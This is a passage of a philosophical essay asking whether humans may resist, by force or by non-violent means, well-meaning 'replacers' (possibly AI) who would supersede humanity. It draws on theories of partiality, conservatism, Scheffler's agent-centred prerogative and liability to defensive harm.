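Pugh and colleagues try to separate good group loyalties from bad ones by adapting Thomas Hurka's account of partiality towards fellow citizens. Hurka thinks this partiality rests on people's shared history and the good they have produced together. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but because it is evil, it gives them no reason to favour each other. A perfect replica of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but no history with him. Most fellow citizens never meet, but together they may have built something as valuable as a national health service.

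Humanity can meet both conditions to some extent. Humans share the biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and they have produced science and art. Pugh and colleagues add that a person's life may go worse without other humans, even those she will never know, because much of its meaning comes from taking part in projects that all humans share. A composer who learned that she would be the last human alive might well stop composing, however much the replacers enjoyed her music.

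This account explains better than Williams does why species could differ from race, but it makes loyalty depend on humanity's record. That common history includes slavery and genocide as well as penicillin. Pugh and colleagues think it plausible that the good outweighs the bad, and someone who agrees can be loyal in good conscience. But a judge who has read the same history could reasonably think this loyalty should be weaker than loyalty to a blameless friend.

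They then consider how much partiality towards humanity could justify. It might serve as a tie-breaker when a rescuer can save either a human or an equally valuable alien. They also make the much stronger suggestion that we might be permitted to save humanity instead of an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point". That is close to the permission resisters want. But in both rescue cases the aliens are already in danger and humans did nothing to put them there, whereas resisters who use force would create the danger themselves.

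### Refusing a better replacement

Some opponents of handing the future to artificial intelligence compare humanity to a family. Nobody would agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that cleverer, kinder and happier people could replace them.

Much of the horror in this example comes from the killing and sterilising, which would be just as monstrous if done to a stranger's family, so the example does not show what loyalty adds. Suppose instead that a woman's relatives would be equally happy abroad, never to be heard from again, and that better relatives were willing to move in. She would still say no, even though nobody's rights are at risk. This version isolates her attachment and shows that preferring one's own can be perfectly sane even when something better is available.

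The woman who turns down better relatives deprives nobody of a life, so her case does not show that the preference for one's own outweighs every cost to others. The fact that we evolved this preference does not help justify it either, because we also evolved an urge to hurt people who get in our way, and we try to control that urge.

If loyalty to humanity is like loyalty to a family, it is also compatible with some kinds of replacement. Parents do not usually object to being succeeded by their children. If each generation of humans changed itself a little and welcomed the next, the last might be as different from us as the replacers are, without anyone having been disloyal. A resister who objects out of family feeling should therefore care whether the replacers are strangers or descendants.

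G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. This reason for keeping a thing need not depend on whose it is. Pugh and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Great Pyramid. Suppose that engineers could build a finer pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and using its site. Someone who values the Great Pyramid as the particular thing it is has a reason to refuse, whether or not she is Egyptian.

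Cohen calls this "particular value" and distinguishes it from personal value, which depends on a thing's relation to the person who values it. A family might keep a shabby dining table because a much-loved grandfather built it, though nobody else has any reason to want it. He thinks humans have both kinds of value. In his view, we should preserve them because they are valuable creatures and also because "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our faults, since he thinks bad traits such as envy help make us the particular creatures we cherish.

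Unlike loyalty, particular value gives the replacers themselves a reason to keep humanity, and beings as wise as they are might be expected to recognise it. But the argument may count the same value twice. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. On that explanation, the Great Pyramid was the better pyramid all along. If humanity's long history adds value in the same way, the stipulation already includes it.

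Cohen's defenders can avoid this by saying that our reasons to preserve value are stronger than our reasons to create it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of the intuition and prefers the "object-affecting" one, which considers how the valuable thing itself is affected. Destroying the old pyramid harms it, whereas leaving a new one unbuilt harms no pyramid. This difference resembles the one between saving people and creating them, and both matter much less if the replacers already exist and need the Earth to survive.

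Even a successful version of Cohen's argument would protect less than the resisters want. The replacers might be able to preserve humanity as a particular valuable thing by keeping only a few million people, just as a museum can preserve a craft by employing a handful of weavers. Everyone else would have to appeal to their own right to live. The argument also applies to the replacers' civilisation, if it exists, so resisters who destroyed it to save humanity would be destroying one irreplaceable thing for the sake of another.

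### Scheffler's multiplier

None of these arguments puts a figure on how far a person may favour her own side. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, at least describes what such a figure would have to do. He proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which is a form of agent-relative permission. Suppose that each person may count his own interests M times as heavily as anyone else's. He may then do the act he prefers, P, unless some alternative, Q, meets both of these conditions:

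- Q would have a better outcome than P, judged impartially.
- The total net loss to others from his doing P instead of Q is more than M times the net loss to him from doing Q instead of P.

If M is 5, a man may keep a holiday worth 10 units of welfare to him when giving it up would bring others 50 units, but not when it would bring them 51. He may give it up in either case, because Scheffler's prerogative never forbids anyone to do what is impartially best. It therefore gives no grounds for calling the collaborators traitors.

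The rule gives the resister almost no justification for acting to save her own life. Suppose one woman could stop the replacement single-handed. On the figures in the earlier example, she would deprive the replacers of 8,000 billion units and preserve 500 billion for the other humans. Others would lose about 7,500 billion on balance, while she would gain 50. To be permitted to act, she would have to give her own life 150 billion times as much weight as anyone else's.

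She has a much stronger case if she may give extra weight to all of humanity's losses. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads Scheffler's permission broadly enough to allow this, since he thinks it covers whatever a person naturally wants, including somebody else's well-being. In its simple version, the rule then lets a loyal resister favour her own side if M times its loss is at least as great as the others' gain. On the same figures, M must be at least 16.

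The required figure changes a great deal with the details of the example:

| What the resisters are fighting for | Humans' loss if they give way (billions) | Replacers' gain (billions) | Smallest M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world with only humans | 500 | 8,000 | 16 |
| The same, with new lives counting at a tenth | 500 | 800 | 1.6 |
| A shared world in which humans use 7% | 500 | 560 | 1.12 |
| A shared world in which humans use 1% | 500 | 80 | 0.16 |

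In the last case humans need no favouritism, because sharing is impartially best. In the case before it, even McMahan's "marginally more" might be enough. But Scheffler's rule compares the preferred act with every alternative. If the replacers would agree to share, humans would lose nothing by accepting, so no value of M would permit them to fight for the whole planet.

At the other extreme, Häggström's figures for a human reserve in the Milky Way were 10²⁴ beings against 10⁴⁵. Even if all these beings were equally happy, M would have to be 10²¹. Any fixed multiplier fails if the replacers are numerous enough. Scheffler raises a possible solution when he asks whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, however much others stand to gain. If losing one's life along with everyone one loves is such a sacrifice, the resisters don't need a value of M.

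### Kagan's rich uncle

Scheffler's rule depends on how much others lose, but not on whether the agent causes the loss. Kagan objects to this in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). Most of us think we are not required to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. M, the extra weight the rule lets me give my own interests, must therefore be large enough for my $10,000 to outweigh someone else's life. But the same M would permit me to kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

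The multiplier of 16 has equally alarming results. If I may count my own life 16 times as heavily as anyone else's, I may kill up to 16 strangers to save myself, provided that all our lives are worth the same. If I may give that weight to human lives in general, I may kill ten innocent replacers, each with a welfare of 80, to save one human with a welfare of 50. This holds even if the replacers have threatened no one and I kill them to give their organs to the human.

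Scheffler answers Kagan in an essay he added to the revised edition of his book. He argues that the two cases do not require the same sacrifice from the agent. Someone who keeps his savings keeps $10,000, but someone who murders his uncle gets the money together with horror, shame and the risk of prison. Forgoing the inheritance is therefore a smaller sacrifice than giving up the savings. Most murderers face these harms, but a resister is unlikely to, since her neighbours may honour her for what she did.

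He also points out that a general practice of killing for personal advantage would be catastrophic, while a general practice of keeping one's savings is merely not very good. This does apply to the resisters, since the galaxy would be dangerous if every species were willing to kill sixteen outsiders for each of its own. But a rule that weighs single acts would not count the effects of a general practice. Scheffler suggests that these effects might support a rule against harming people for the sake of a worse outcome.

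Finally, he suggests building such a rule into the prerogative. On this "no-harm" version, people may favour their own interests so long as they do not harm others in pursuit of an outcome that is less than the best, so a man may keep his savings but may not kill his uncle for the money. He thinks this view is consistent, but he is less sure that anyone has found a satisfying reason for it.

Under the no-harm version of the prerogative, the resisters may not harm anyone to bring about a human victory, because that victory is by stipulation not the best outcome. Scheffler's theory does not, however, forbid harming people to bring about the best outcome. If replacement is the best outcome available, the replacers may therefore kill every human being, and the humans may not fight back. Under the original version, humans could fight back if M were at least 16, but the replacers would still be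 permitted to kill them. Anyone who relies on Scheffler's permission to favour her own side must also accept what his theory permits the other side to do.

Kagan mentions the usual remedy, a separate constraint on harming that applies even when harm would make things better. Such a constraint protects the surgeon's visitor. Scheffler declines to add it because he finds it paradoxical. It can forbid killing one innocent person even when that is the only way to prevent five other murders, and he thinks it is hard to explain why someone who hates murder should refuse to reduce the number of murders.

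Most people accept the constraint against killing anyway, and the resisters have good reason to. It blocks Kagan's objection, so that a multiplier of 16 no longer permits sixteen killings. It also forbids the replacers to kill humans merely because the result would be better. But it protects the replacers too, so a resister who relies on it has to explain why she may shoot at them.

### What loyalty cannot supply

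Loyalty does not give outsiders a reason to accept their loss. The rescuer at the pier loves her brother, but the mother of the two strangers does not, and hearing about that love would not console her. Kagan argues similarly against Scheffler that when people cite their greater concern for their own projects, they are asking for special permission, and we still need a reason to grant it. Kagan suggests that one might come from the value of commitments and close relationships, which people could hardly have if they had to treat everyone alike.

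The mother could accept that reason, because she has children and a brother of her own and would not want to live in a world where nobody was allowed to put them first. The replacers might accept it too, if they have attachments of their own and can imagine meeting somebody still wiser. But although everyone would want permission to save a brother, they would probably also want limits on it. Replacers asked to give up 16 times as much welfare as humans stood to lose could reasonably say that the permission they accepted does not extend that far.

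A loyal person also cannot tell from her loyalty how much weight it should carry. Scheffler calls the precision of his own formula artificial. Cohen would not say how far we should act on his conservative principle when it conflicts with other principles. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer, and partly disagrees with him. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* likewise describes Cohen's bias as "non-absolute". Pugh and colleagues use the qualifier "up to a point" without specifying the limit.

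The pier case can narrow the range a little. If someone may save her brother instead of two strangers, she may give him at least twice a stranger's weight. Perhaps she may still save him instead of five or ten. At some number she should save the strangers, and many people would put that number well below a thousand. Loyalty to an unknown member of one's own species is surely weaker than loyalty to a brother, so if a brother's multiplier were about 10, it would be strange to claim 16 for a human one has never met.

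The resisters' best answer is that each of them would lose her own life and the lives of everyone she has ever known, so she is not choosing between strangers. That makes it more plausible that morality cannot demand the sacrifice, whatever the ratio. But this answer relies on the size of each person's loss, and loyalty to the species adds little to it. It is also less convincing if the replacers would let everyone now alive grow old in peace.

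The replacers can be loyal too. A replacer whose children will have nowhere to live unless humans give up the Earth may love them as much as any human loves hers. If a human may give her own side 16 times the weight, it is hard to see why the replacer may not do the same. The replacers already come out ahead when both sides count equally, so the extra weight only increases their lead. This matters less if the children do not exist yet, because a being who only hopes for descendants has nobody to be loyal to, except perhaps the civilisation that would raise them.

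We judge between two loyal armies by who attacked whom and what each side was trying to take, and the same goes for resisters and replacers. Once someone has shown that humanity may be defended by force, loyalty can explain why humans in particular should defend it.

Finally, permission to decline a sacrifice does not include permission to harm anyone. The rescuer may swim to her brother and leave the two strangers to drown, but she may not pull them off a piece of driftwood so that he can have it, even though the same two people would die and the same one would survive. Loyalty gives her a reason to choose whom to help, and the strangers have no right to be chosen, but they do have a right not to be drowned by her.

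By the same reasoning, a loyal human may do a good deal to obstruct the replacers without attacking them. She may refuse to work on their project, persuade others to refuse, and hide when they come for her. If replacement cannot go ahead without her help, withholding it will make the world worse, but Scheffler's prerogative was designed to permit such choices, at least where the others' gain is not too large. If she shoots the replacers, she is in the position of the woman at the driftwood, unless they have done something that makes shooting them permissible.

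## Whether well-meaning replacers forfeit protection from attack

It takes more than posing a threat to lose one's protection from attack. Many people would think the replacers' intention to end humanity is enough to let humans attack them, which McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, calls the orthodox view. This view has a long history in just war theory, which counts people as innocent only if they are doing no harm. Anyone who is doing harm loses immunity to attack, whatever their reasons. McMahan objects that a police officer who shoots at a murderer to stop him from killing again is doing harm, so the orthodox view would let the murderer shoot back, which is clearly wrong.

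Someone who is liable to a harm has no right against it, so she cannot claim compensation and normally may not fight back. Being liable is much weaker than deserving to suffer. As McMahan uses the term, it implies only that if someone has to be harmed, it is just for the liable person to be the one. The resisters can therefore think the replacers liable without thinking them wicked. If the replacers are not liable, shooting one of them wrongs her, and the resisters need another justification.

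### The well, the car and the twin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a few standard cases that philosophers use to test theories of liability. In one, from Nozick, the wind blows a woman down a well with a man at the bottom. She will crush him and survive unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. In another, a careful driver loses control of her well-kept car through no fault of her own. She will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her inside. In the last, a resident mistakes a stranded motorist for the motorist's murderous twin.

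None of these people is to blame, so all three are innocent threateners. But they contribute very differently to the danger. The falling woman does nothing. The driver chose to drive, knowing that even careful drivers occasionally kill someone. The resident is deliberately trying to kill the man in front of her.

Meaning well does not make the replacers innocent in the way the falling woman is. The wind carried her, whereas they have considered what replacement would do to humans, have chosen to go ahead, and could still call it off. They are not much like the driver either, since they plan the end of humanity and he causes harm by accident. The resident comes closest, but she would put down her weapon if she knew who was at the door, while the replacers already know whom they are threatening.

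The replacers' moral position depends on claim B, that they are permitted to bring about the better outcome. If B is true, they are justified threateners. If only A is true, they are sincere agents who wrongly think themselves justified. Beings much wiser than humans could still make this mistake. A brilliant surgeon could know exactly how many patients a visitor's organs would save and still be wrong about whether she is permitted to take them.

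### Mistaken replacers

Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account is the simplest to apply to replacers who wrongly think themselves justified. She holds that if someone will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill her, she has no right that you not kill her. This is so even if she is not at fault, or is not doing anything at all. The man in the well may therefore use his ray gun on the falling woman, because she has no right to kill him and will violate his right if she does. Mistaken replacers will violate the rights of everyone they kill, so on this account they are liable to attack.

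Thomson's critics point out that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet nobody thinks stones violate rights. Her defenders can reply that only moral agents have duties, and that agents sometimes fail in them without doing anything, as when someone forgets a lunch she promised to attend. People who block an escape route pose a harder problem. Someone who maliciously bars the way out of a burning building is surely liable. If that is because of his causal role, a man who has fainted in the doorway should be liable too, but Thomson denies that we may kill him.

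These objections all concern people who exercise no agency. The resisters can accept them all, because the replacers clearly do exercise agency.

Michael Otsuka and McMahan think that liability requires moral responsibility for the threat. For Otsuka, this means being of sound mind, in control of one's actions and aware that they are dangerous. On this account, if someone chooses to do something risky and it goes wrong, it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for her victim to bear it. The driver and the resident are therefore liable, but the falling woman is no more responsible for the danger than a passer-by, so she keeps her right not to be killed.

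This account is weakest in the case of the driver. McMahan says a man is not liable if a terrorist has secretly rigged his phone so that his next call will set off a bomb, because he has no reason to suspect it. But the driver has only slightly more reason to expect that she will kill someone, and it seems harsh that she should lose her life over so small a difference. The pedestrian also knew that people who walk beside roads sometimes get hit. Seth Lazar asks why the two of them should not toss a coin.

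Mistaken replacers meet all of Otsuka's conditions, and they cannot plead bad luck. They might have a better defence if they think they are morally required to replace humanity. Suppose the resident has been told that the escaped prisoner murders children, and she has a child asleep upstairs. All her evidence indicates that she must shoot. It seems unfair to say that she gambled and lost, because gambles are normally optional. But misleading evidence about the facts excuses her, and the replacers have no such evidence. Their mistake was in their moral reasoning, at the step from A to B.

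For the same reason, the replacers are hard to class as what Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls minimally responsible threateners. These include people who act under duress, people whose cognitive impairments make it very hard to recognise what they ought to do, and people who reasonably but wrongly believe that a risky activity will not cause a wrongful harm. The replacers are neither under duress nor impaired. They know that they will cause harm, and are mistaken only in thinking that it will not be wrongful. If that mistake were enough to make someone only minimally responsible, many sincere fanatics would be only minimally responsible too.

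Good intentions matter most on the culpability account, which holds that a person is liable only if she is to blame for the threat. In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) states that defensive force does not wrong an aggressor if he has formed an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, he has no justification or excuse, and the defender must kill him to survive. Such force also does not wrong him if he knowingly and without excuse makes the defender believe that these conditions are met. The driver, the resident and the falling woman are not liable on this account.

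Mistaken replacers knowingly set out to kill, and by definition they have no justification. Whether they forfeit protection from attack therefore depends on whether honest moral error excuses them. A colonial governor might have villagers shot because they refuse to make way for a hospital. He may be right that the hospital will save more lives than the shooting takes, and he may sincerely believe that this entitles him to shoot. Most of us would still blame him, because we think he should have realized that he had no right to take the villagers' lives.

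The replacers have presumably thought about the question much more carefully than the governor did. They may have conscientiously studied every argument about rights and still reached the wrong conclusion. If so, they might well have an excuse, and the culpability account would imply that they are not liable to attack. McMahan explains, in discussing Ferzan, that on such a view violence against people who are not culpable is never justified, though the defender may have an excuse for it. The humans' right to defend themselves would then depend on how carefully their killers had reasoned about morality, which seems a good reason to reject the account. McMahan defended a version of it in 1994 but now considers it too restrictive.

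On Jonathan Quong's moral status account, a threatener is liable if she is responsible for the threat and treats her victim as if he lacked a right that he has. The resident is liable because her act would be permissible only if the man at her door had lost his right not to be killed. Quong argues that the driver is not liable, because everyone benefits from careful driving and so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. She has made no mistake about the pedestrian's rights, even though she is about to kill him.

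On this account, whether mistaken replacers are liable to attack depends on what their mistake is. Suppose three replacers do the same thing for different reasons. One thinks that humans are too primitive to have a right to life, and another thinks that nobody has rights and that only total welfare matters. Both treat humans as if they lacked a right to life, so both are liable. The third believes that humans have the same right to life as anyone else, but wrongly thinks that the good of replacement gives her a lesser-evil justification for infringing it. The account therefore seems to imply that she is not liable.

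According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark objected in 2026 that Quong's account wrongly lets people keep their protection from attack when they mistakenly believe that they have a lesser-evil justification. Suppose a woman is about to turn a trolley onto a workman to save a stranger from losing a foot. She agrees that the workman has a right to life, but thinks that saving the foot outweighs it. It would be strange if stopping her wronged her just because she had acknowledged his right before overriding it. Clark also objects that the account leaves out people who are mistaken about whether they are endangering anyone. He thinks that the best reading of treating someone "as if" she lacks rights leads back to Thomson's causal account.

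The objection matters because we should expect replacers of the third kind. Wise and kind beings would hardly deny that humans have a right to life, but they might well overestimate what can outweigh it. Quong could reply that the third replacer also disrespects humans, by treating their right as weaker than it is. Christie's description of Quong's account in *Mortal Mistakes* would allow this reply, since on that description people become liable by treating others with less respect than they are due. (Christie thinks Quong was wrong to treat culpability as irrelevant.) With this amendment, all three replacers are liable, as they surely should be. All three are doing the same thing to the same people, and those people should not have to find out which theory each replacer holds before deciding which replacers they may stop.

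Mistaken replacers are therefore liable on every account except the culpability account, if Quong's is amended in this way. Their kindness does not restore their protection from attack, though it may well affect how we should feel about them.

### Which of the replacers are liable

Liability belongs to individuals, not species. If there are 100 billion replacers, some are infants and others may have argued against the plan from the beginning. These individuals threaten nobody and have lost no rights.

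Liability to attack is harder to judge for people who help from a distance. Suppose Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy shoots them at a victim who can save herself only by killing Annabel or Annika. Most people think she may do so, though neither is shooting at her. By the same reasoning, the engineers who build the replacers' equipment are as liable as those who switch it on.

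An engineer could object that the project would have gone ahead without her. In one hypothetical case, a man is drowning his victim in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for a $20 reward. It takes only 100 litres to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. The victim still seems to be permitted to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. But some philosophers think that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed, and they could say the same about a replacer who mends the engineers' roads.

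The replacer who designed the plan may have retired long ago. A case in McMahan's 1994 article bears on her. Two miners are trapped underground with enough air for one to survive until help comes. One of them caused the collapse in order to kill the other, and he has a small oxygen tank. He is no longer attacking anyone, but McMahan thinks the innocent miner may take the tank, even though this will kill the guilty one, because the guilty miner is the reason someone has to die. McMahan's argument relies on the miner's guilt, so it applies fully to a designer only if she is culpable. On the responsibility account, it might be enough that she knew what she was designing.

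### Justified replacers

Ferzan's account clearly implies that justified replacers are not liable, because they are not to blame. Thomson gives no explicit answer. She explains why people may defend themselves against rights violations but, as McMahan points out, does not discuss permissible infringements. Since nothing in her theory would make justified threateners liable, it seems to imply that they are not.

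The responsibility account seems to imply that justified replacers are liable to defensive harm, because they knowingly threaten people who have not lost their rights and so are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. McMahan avoids this result by adding that moral justification exempts a person from such liability. Helen Frowe and Quong agree that it does. Uwe Steinhoff, Adam Hosein, David Rodin and Kaila Draper think that threatening someone with harm they have a right against is enough for liability, even if the threat is justified.

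Suppose an engineer is about to save five people by turning a trolley towards a workman on a side track, who can stop her only by killing her with a grenade. Many people think he may throw it. This does not show that she is liable to be killed, because he might be permitted to kill her even if she has kept her rights. If she were liable, killing her would not wrong her, and he could truthfully tell her widower that she had no complaint, even though she was doing the right thing.

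McMahan defends the exemption by treating liability as a matter of how to distribute unavoidable harm justly. He sees no reason why justice should direct that harm towards people who are acting as they should. He also argues that liability would have unacceptable consequences. If the replacers had lost their right not to be killed, an uninvolved third species could kill them to protect us, and they would have no right to defend themselves, although they were acting for good moral reasons. McMahan's own example is a bomber crew on a justified mission that will also kill some villagers. He thinks it would be ad hoc to say that the crew have lost their rights against the villagers but not against everyone else.

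In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff (2016) replies that liability alone does not justify anything. A 500-year-old oak has no right not to be cut down, but that gives nobody a reason to cut it down. Outsiders would need a further reason to kill the replacers, such as having family among the humans. The replacers could still shoot back if their project were important enough, but not as an exercise of a right of self-defence. McMahan sees no morally important difference between the two sides except that one justifiably attacked first. Steinhoff thinks that difference is enough, because the replacers infringe people's rights by attacking, whereas humans infringe nobody's rights by living where they have always lived.

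Steinhoff then accuses McMahan of inconsistency. In McMahan's theory, people lose their rights through their own responsible actions. The victims of a justified attack have done nothing to lose their right to life, so Steinhoff asks how they could have lost the right to defend it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because keeping a right does not entitle someone to defend it by every means. If I can stop a murderer only with a grenade that will also kill two passers-by, I may not throw it, although I have done nothing to lose my right to life. McMahan can say the same about killing justified attackers, without claiming that their victims have forfeited any rights.

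Steinhoff has a stronger objection about numbers. If justified attackers are not liable and their victims may not kill them, anyone who tries to kill them becomes liable. Steinhoff imagines a raid that will save 100 innocent people and kill five villagers. Another 500 villagers will defend the five with anti-aircraft guns, and the raiders must kill all 500 to reach their target. McMahan believes that a person may kill any number of liable people in self-defence. His theory therefore permits the raiders to kill 505 people to save 100.

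This would be a frightening result for humanity. The replacers' justification presumably depends on weighing human deaths against what replacement achieves. Each human who took up arms would become liable to be killed, and her death would no longer count against the plan in the same way. The more people resisted, the easier it would be to justify killing them. McMahan could avoid this without giving up the exemption if he accepted a limit on how many liable people may be killed, especially when they have a good excuse, and few excuses are better than trying to save one's own life.

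### Compensation and the insulin

Steinhoff also argues that innocent people injured by justified attackers can demand compensation from them, while attackers injured by their victims' self-defence can demand none. Steinhoff concludes that the attackers wrong the victims but the victims do not wrong the attackers.

But a right to compensation does not always come with a right to use force. When a government demolishes a house to build a road, it owes the owner money, but she may not fight off the demolition crew. McMahan makes the point with a case about insulin. A passer-by finds a stranger in a diabetic coma who will die within minutes without an injection. She knows that the owner of the house across the street keeps plenty of insulin, but he is out. She breaks in, takes some and saves the stranger's life. The law would require her to pay for the insulin and the broken door, and many people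 think morality would too. Yet if the owner had been at home and unwilling to give up any insulin, he would not have been allowed to injure her to keep it, so she can owe him compensation without being liable to attack.

McMahan also doubts that the passer-by should pay. He thinks it would be fairer for the diabetic to pay, since he benefited, and fairest for everyone to share the cost through a public fund. McMahan thinks that if the diabetic had broken in himself, he would have been liable to compensate the owner but still not liable to attack. Replacers who take the Earth because they are running out of air are rescuing themselves as well as one another, so they would themselves owe a great deal of compensation to any last generation of humans they left alive.

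Steinhoff rejects McMahan's conclusion. He thinks it is wrong for the owner to stop the passer-by because a life is at stake, whether or not she is justified. In his version of the case, the owner has two equally effective doses, and she takes the much more expensive one out of spite, with no time to swap them. She is not justified in taking that dose, but the owner still may not stop her, because the diabetic would die. Conversely, someone can be liable even though we should leave him alone. If a dictator's son is about to slap me, and his father will kill 100 people if I defend myself, I should take the slap.

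Steinhoff adds that the passer-by takes only property, so even if her justification protects her from attack, a justification for killing people might not protect the killer. He cites the principle in German law that nobody can reasonably be expected to sacrifice life or limb for strangers. McMahan anticipates part of this objection by imagining that the insulin is so costly that the owner would have no duty to give it up. He thinks the owner still would not be permitted to seriously injure the passer-by. Steinhoff agrees that killing or mutilating her would be disproportionate, but sees nothing wrong with a push or a punch.

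McMahan's case defeats the argument from compensation by showing that someone can owe money for an act without having been liable to attack while doing it. It does not establish that justification removes liability, because Steinhoff can explain the owner's duty without that claim. The case of the engineer at the switch is better evidence, since it is hard to believe that she lost all claim to her life by doing the right thing. Justified replacers are therefore probably not liable to attack, and resisters who face them cannot rely on the answer that works against mistaken replacers.

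### Replacement that wrongs nobody

All of these accounts assume that a liable person threatens to wrong somebody. The replacers might wrong nobody. Suppose they open free fertility clinics, and kill and sterilise no one. Couples who go there know what they are choosing. Each generation of children is a little less human than the last, until every child born is a replacer. The children are glad to be alive, and none of them would otherwise have existed. May a resister injure the staff to close a clinic?

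Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, argue that people can be liable to defensive harm without threatening to wrong anyone. In their main example, Alma can conserve resources or deplete them. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better for a century, but several centuries later life will be much worse, though still worth living. The people alive then would not have existed if she had conserved, so she has not made any of them worse off, and it is hard to see whom she has wronged. Bowen and Goodrich stipulate that depletion is nevertheless impermissible, and they think we could harm Alma to some extent to prevent it without wronging her. To support this, they imagine that we could also stop Alma by startling her, which would require doing equal harm to an uninvolved woman, Bea. Surely we should harm Alma rather than Bea, and we would not owe Alma compensation afterwards.

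They conclude that a person can be liable only if her act is impermissible, all things considered, but that the act need not wrong anyone. They suggest that someone who chose to cause human extinction might be liable on these grounds, because of the value that would be lost or the terrible vice the choice would show.

This would help the resisters only if running the clinics were impermissible. Alma makes the distant future worse, but the replacers by stipulation make it better, so the obvious reason for thinking the clinics impermissible does not apply. The replacers also mean well, so it is hard to accuse them of a terrible vice. A resister would have to argue that it is wrong to let something as valuable as humanity disappear even when something better replaces it, as Cohen's conservatism might imply. She could then hold the staff liable to some harm. She would not need this argument if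 the clinics lied to their patients, who would then have an ordinary complaint.

Even then, she probably could not kill the staff. Bowen and Goodrich discuss a man who freely agrees to let someone kill him as a side effect of sparing a stranger ten hours of migraine. They think the killer would act impermissibly but would not wrong the man, who has waived his right. We could harm the killer to stop him but not kill him, because killing a person who has consented is a less serious wrong than killing one who has not. If the clinics wrong nobody, their staff should have at least as much protection.

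Bowen and Goodrich's condition also implies that justified replacers are not liable, since a justified act is permissible. Steinhoff would reject the condition because of this implication. The table shows what each account implies about the two kinds of replacer.

| What makes someone liable | Mistaken replacers (only A is true) | Justified replacers (B is true) |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability for the threat | Liable unless their moral error excuses them | Not liable |
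| Being about to violate a right | Liable | Apparently not liable |
| Moral responsibility for the threat | Liable | Not liable if justification gives an exemption |
| Treating people as if they lacked rights | Liable if they deny that humans have the right; disputed if they think it is outweighed | Not liable |
| Any threat to someone who has a right against it | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility for a seriously impermissible act | Liable, perhaps even if they wrong nobody | Not liable |

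## Which forms of resistance the threatened may use

If the replacers are justified in ending humanity and therefore not liable to attack, both sides keep their right to life. Humans can still resist in many ways without killing anybody. Breaking a machine, for example, needs a different justification from shooting its operator.

### Five villagers and a bomber crew

McMahan examines a much smaller case of the same kind. Five airmen are fighting in a just humanitarian war. Bombing a certain military target will save 100 civilians from being killed by enemy soldiers, and nothing else will save any of them. But the target is on the border with a neutral country, and debris from the explosion will kill all five residents of a village on the other side, who are recluses with no special ties to one another. The airmen know this and regret it. The villagers know all about the mission and have an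 anti-aircraft gun.

McMahan stipulates that the raid is justified as the lesser evil. It saves 20 people for each person it kills, whereas turning the runaway trolley saves only five. He also stipulates that the villagers would have no duty to give up their lives for the civilians.

The villagers cannot justify shooting down the plane as the lesser evil, because it would kill five people to save five, and the 100 civilians would die too. Yet most people McMahan has discussed the case with think the villagers may shoot. He compares it to the Winter War. The Soviet Union wanted a piece of Finland to help defend Leningrad against the Nazis, and offered a larger piece of its own territory in exchange. The Finns refused, and the Soviets invaded. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of Leningrad, so the Soviets' fear for the city was reasonable. Even if that fear gave them a lesser-evil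 justification for invading, few people would conclude that the Finns should have let them in.

McMahan once defended the villagers' right to shoot down the plane. He now distrusts the intuition that they have this right and thinks the balance of reasons is against them, though he does not call his arguments decisive. He changed his mind after separating the objection that shooting down the plane prevents a rescue from the objection that it kills people who have kept their right to life.

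### Jamming the bomb doors

McMahan tests the first objection alone by imagining that the villagers have a remote control that can jam the plane's bomb doors. If they use it, the airmen fly home unharmed and the 100 civilians die. He provisionally concludes that they may use it.

His argument starts with the workman on the side track. Suppose the workman can reach two switches. The first would turn the trolley towards him and save the five, and almost everyone agrees that he may leave it alone. The second would disable the bystander's switch, so that she could not turn the trolley towards him. If he may refuse to turn the trolley towards himself, it seems that he may also stop her from doing it.

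McMahan answers the objection that five lives are too few to set against 100 by arguing that it matters how the 100 would die. I may not stop a murderer with a grenade that will also kill two passers-by. But suppose I can kill the murderer without hurting anyone else, and he is a surgeon due to perform two operations tomorrow that only he can perform. It seems that I may kill him, although his two patients will die. Using the grenade would kill two innocent people, while killing the surgeon would prevent two from being saved, which counts for less.

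McMahan thinks that if the raid would save enough people, the villagers must let the debris fall on them, and that at some number they might even have to bring it down on themselves. He assumes that saving 100 people is not enough to require them to let it fall.

If 100 billion replacers are running out of air and 10 billion humans disable their landing craft, ten replacers die for each human who lives. That is half the villagers' ratio, so it favours the humans. But McMahan does not say whether the threshold depends on the ratio or on the total, and a net loss of 90 billion lives is enormous. The humans' case is much easier if the replacers are safe and only want room for descendants, because sabotage would then prevent new lives and nobody would die for lack of rescue.

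### Shooting down the plane

The airmen are not liable, they have not consented to die, and their deaths would not be the lesser evil. The only remaining justification for killing them is an agent-relative permission like the one Scheffler proposed, extended to cover killing. Quong, in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, argues that self-defence can sometimes rest on a prerogative to give greater weight to one's own life. This would explain why the man in the well may vaporise the falling woman even if she has lost no right. She has the same prerogative, so she would be permitted to use a ray gun on him if she had one too. On this view, a human may likewise kill a replacer without denying that the replacer has a right to life, and the replacer may shoot back.

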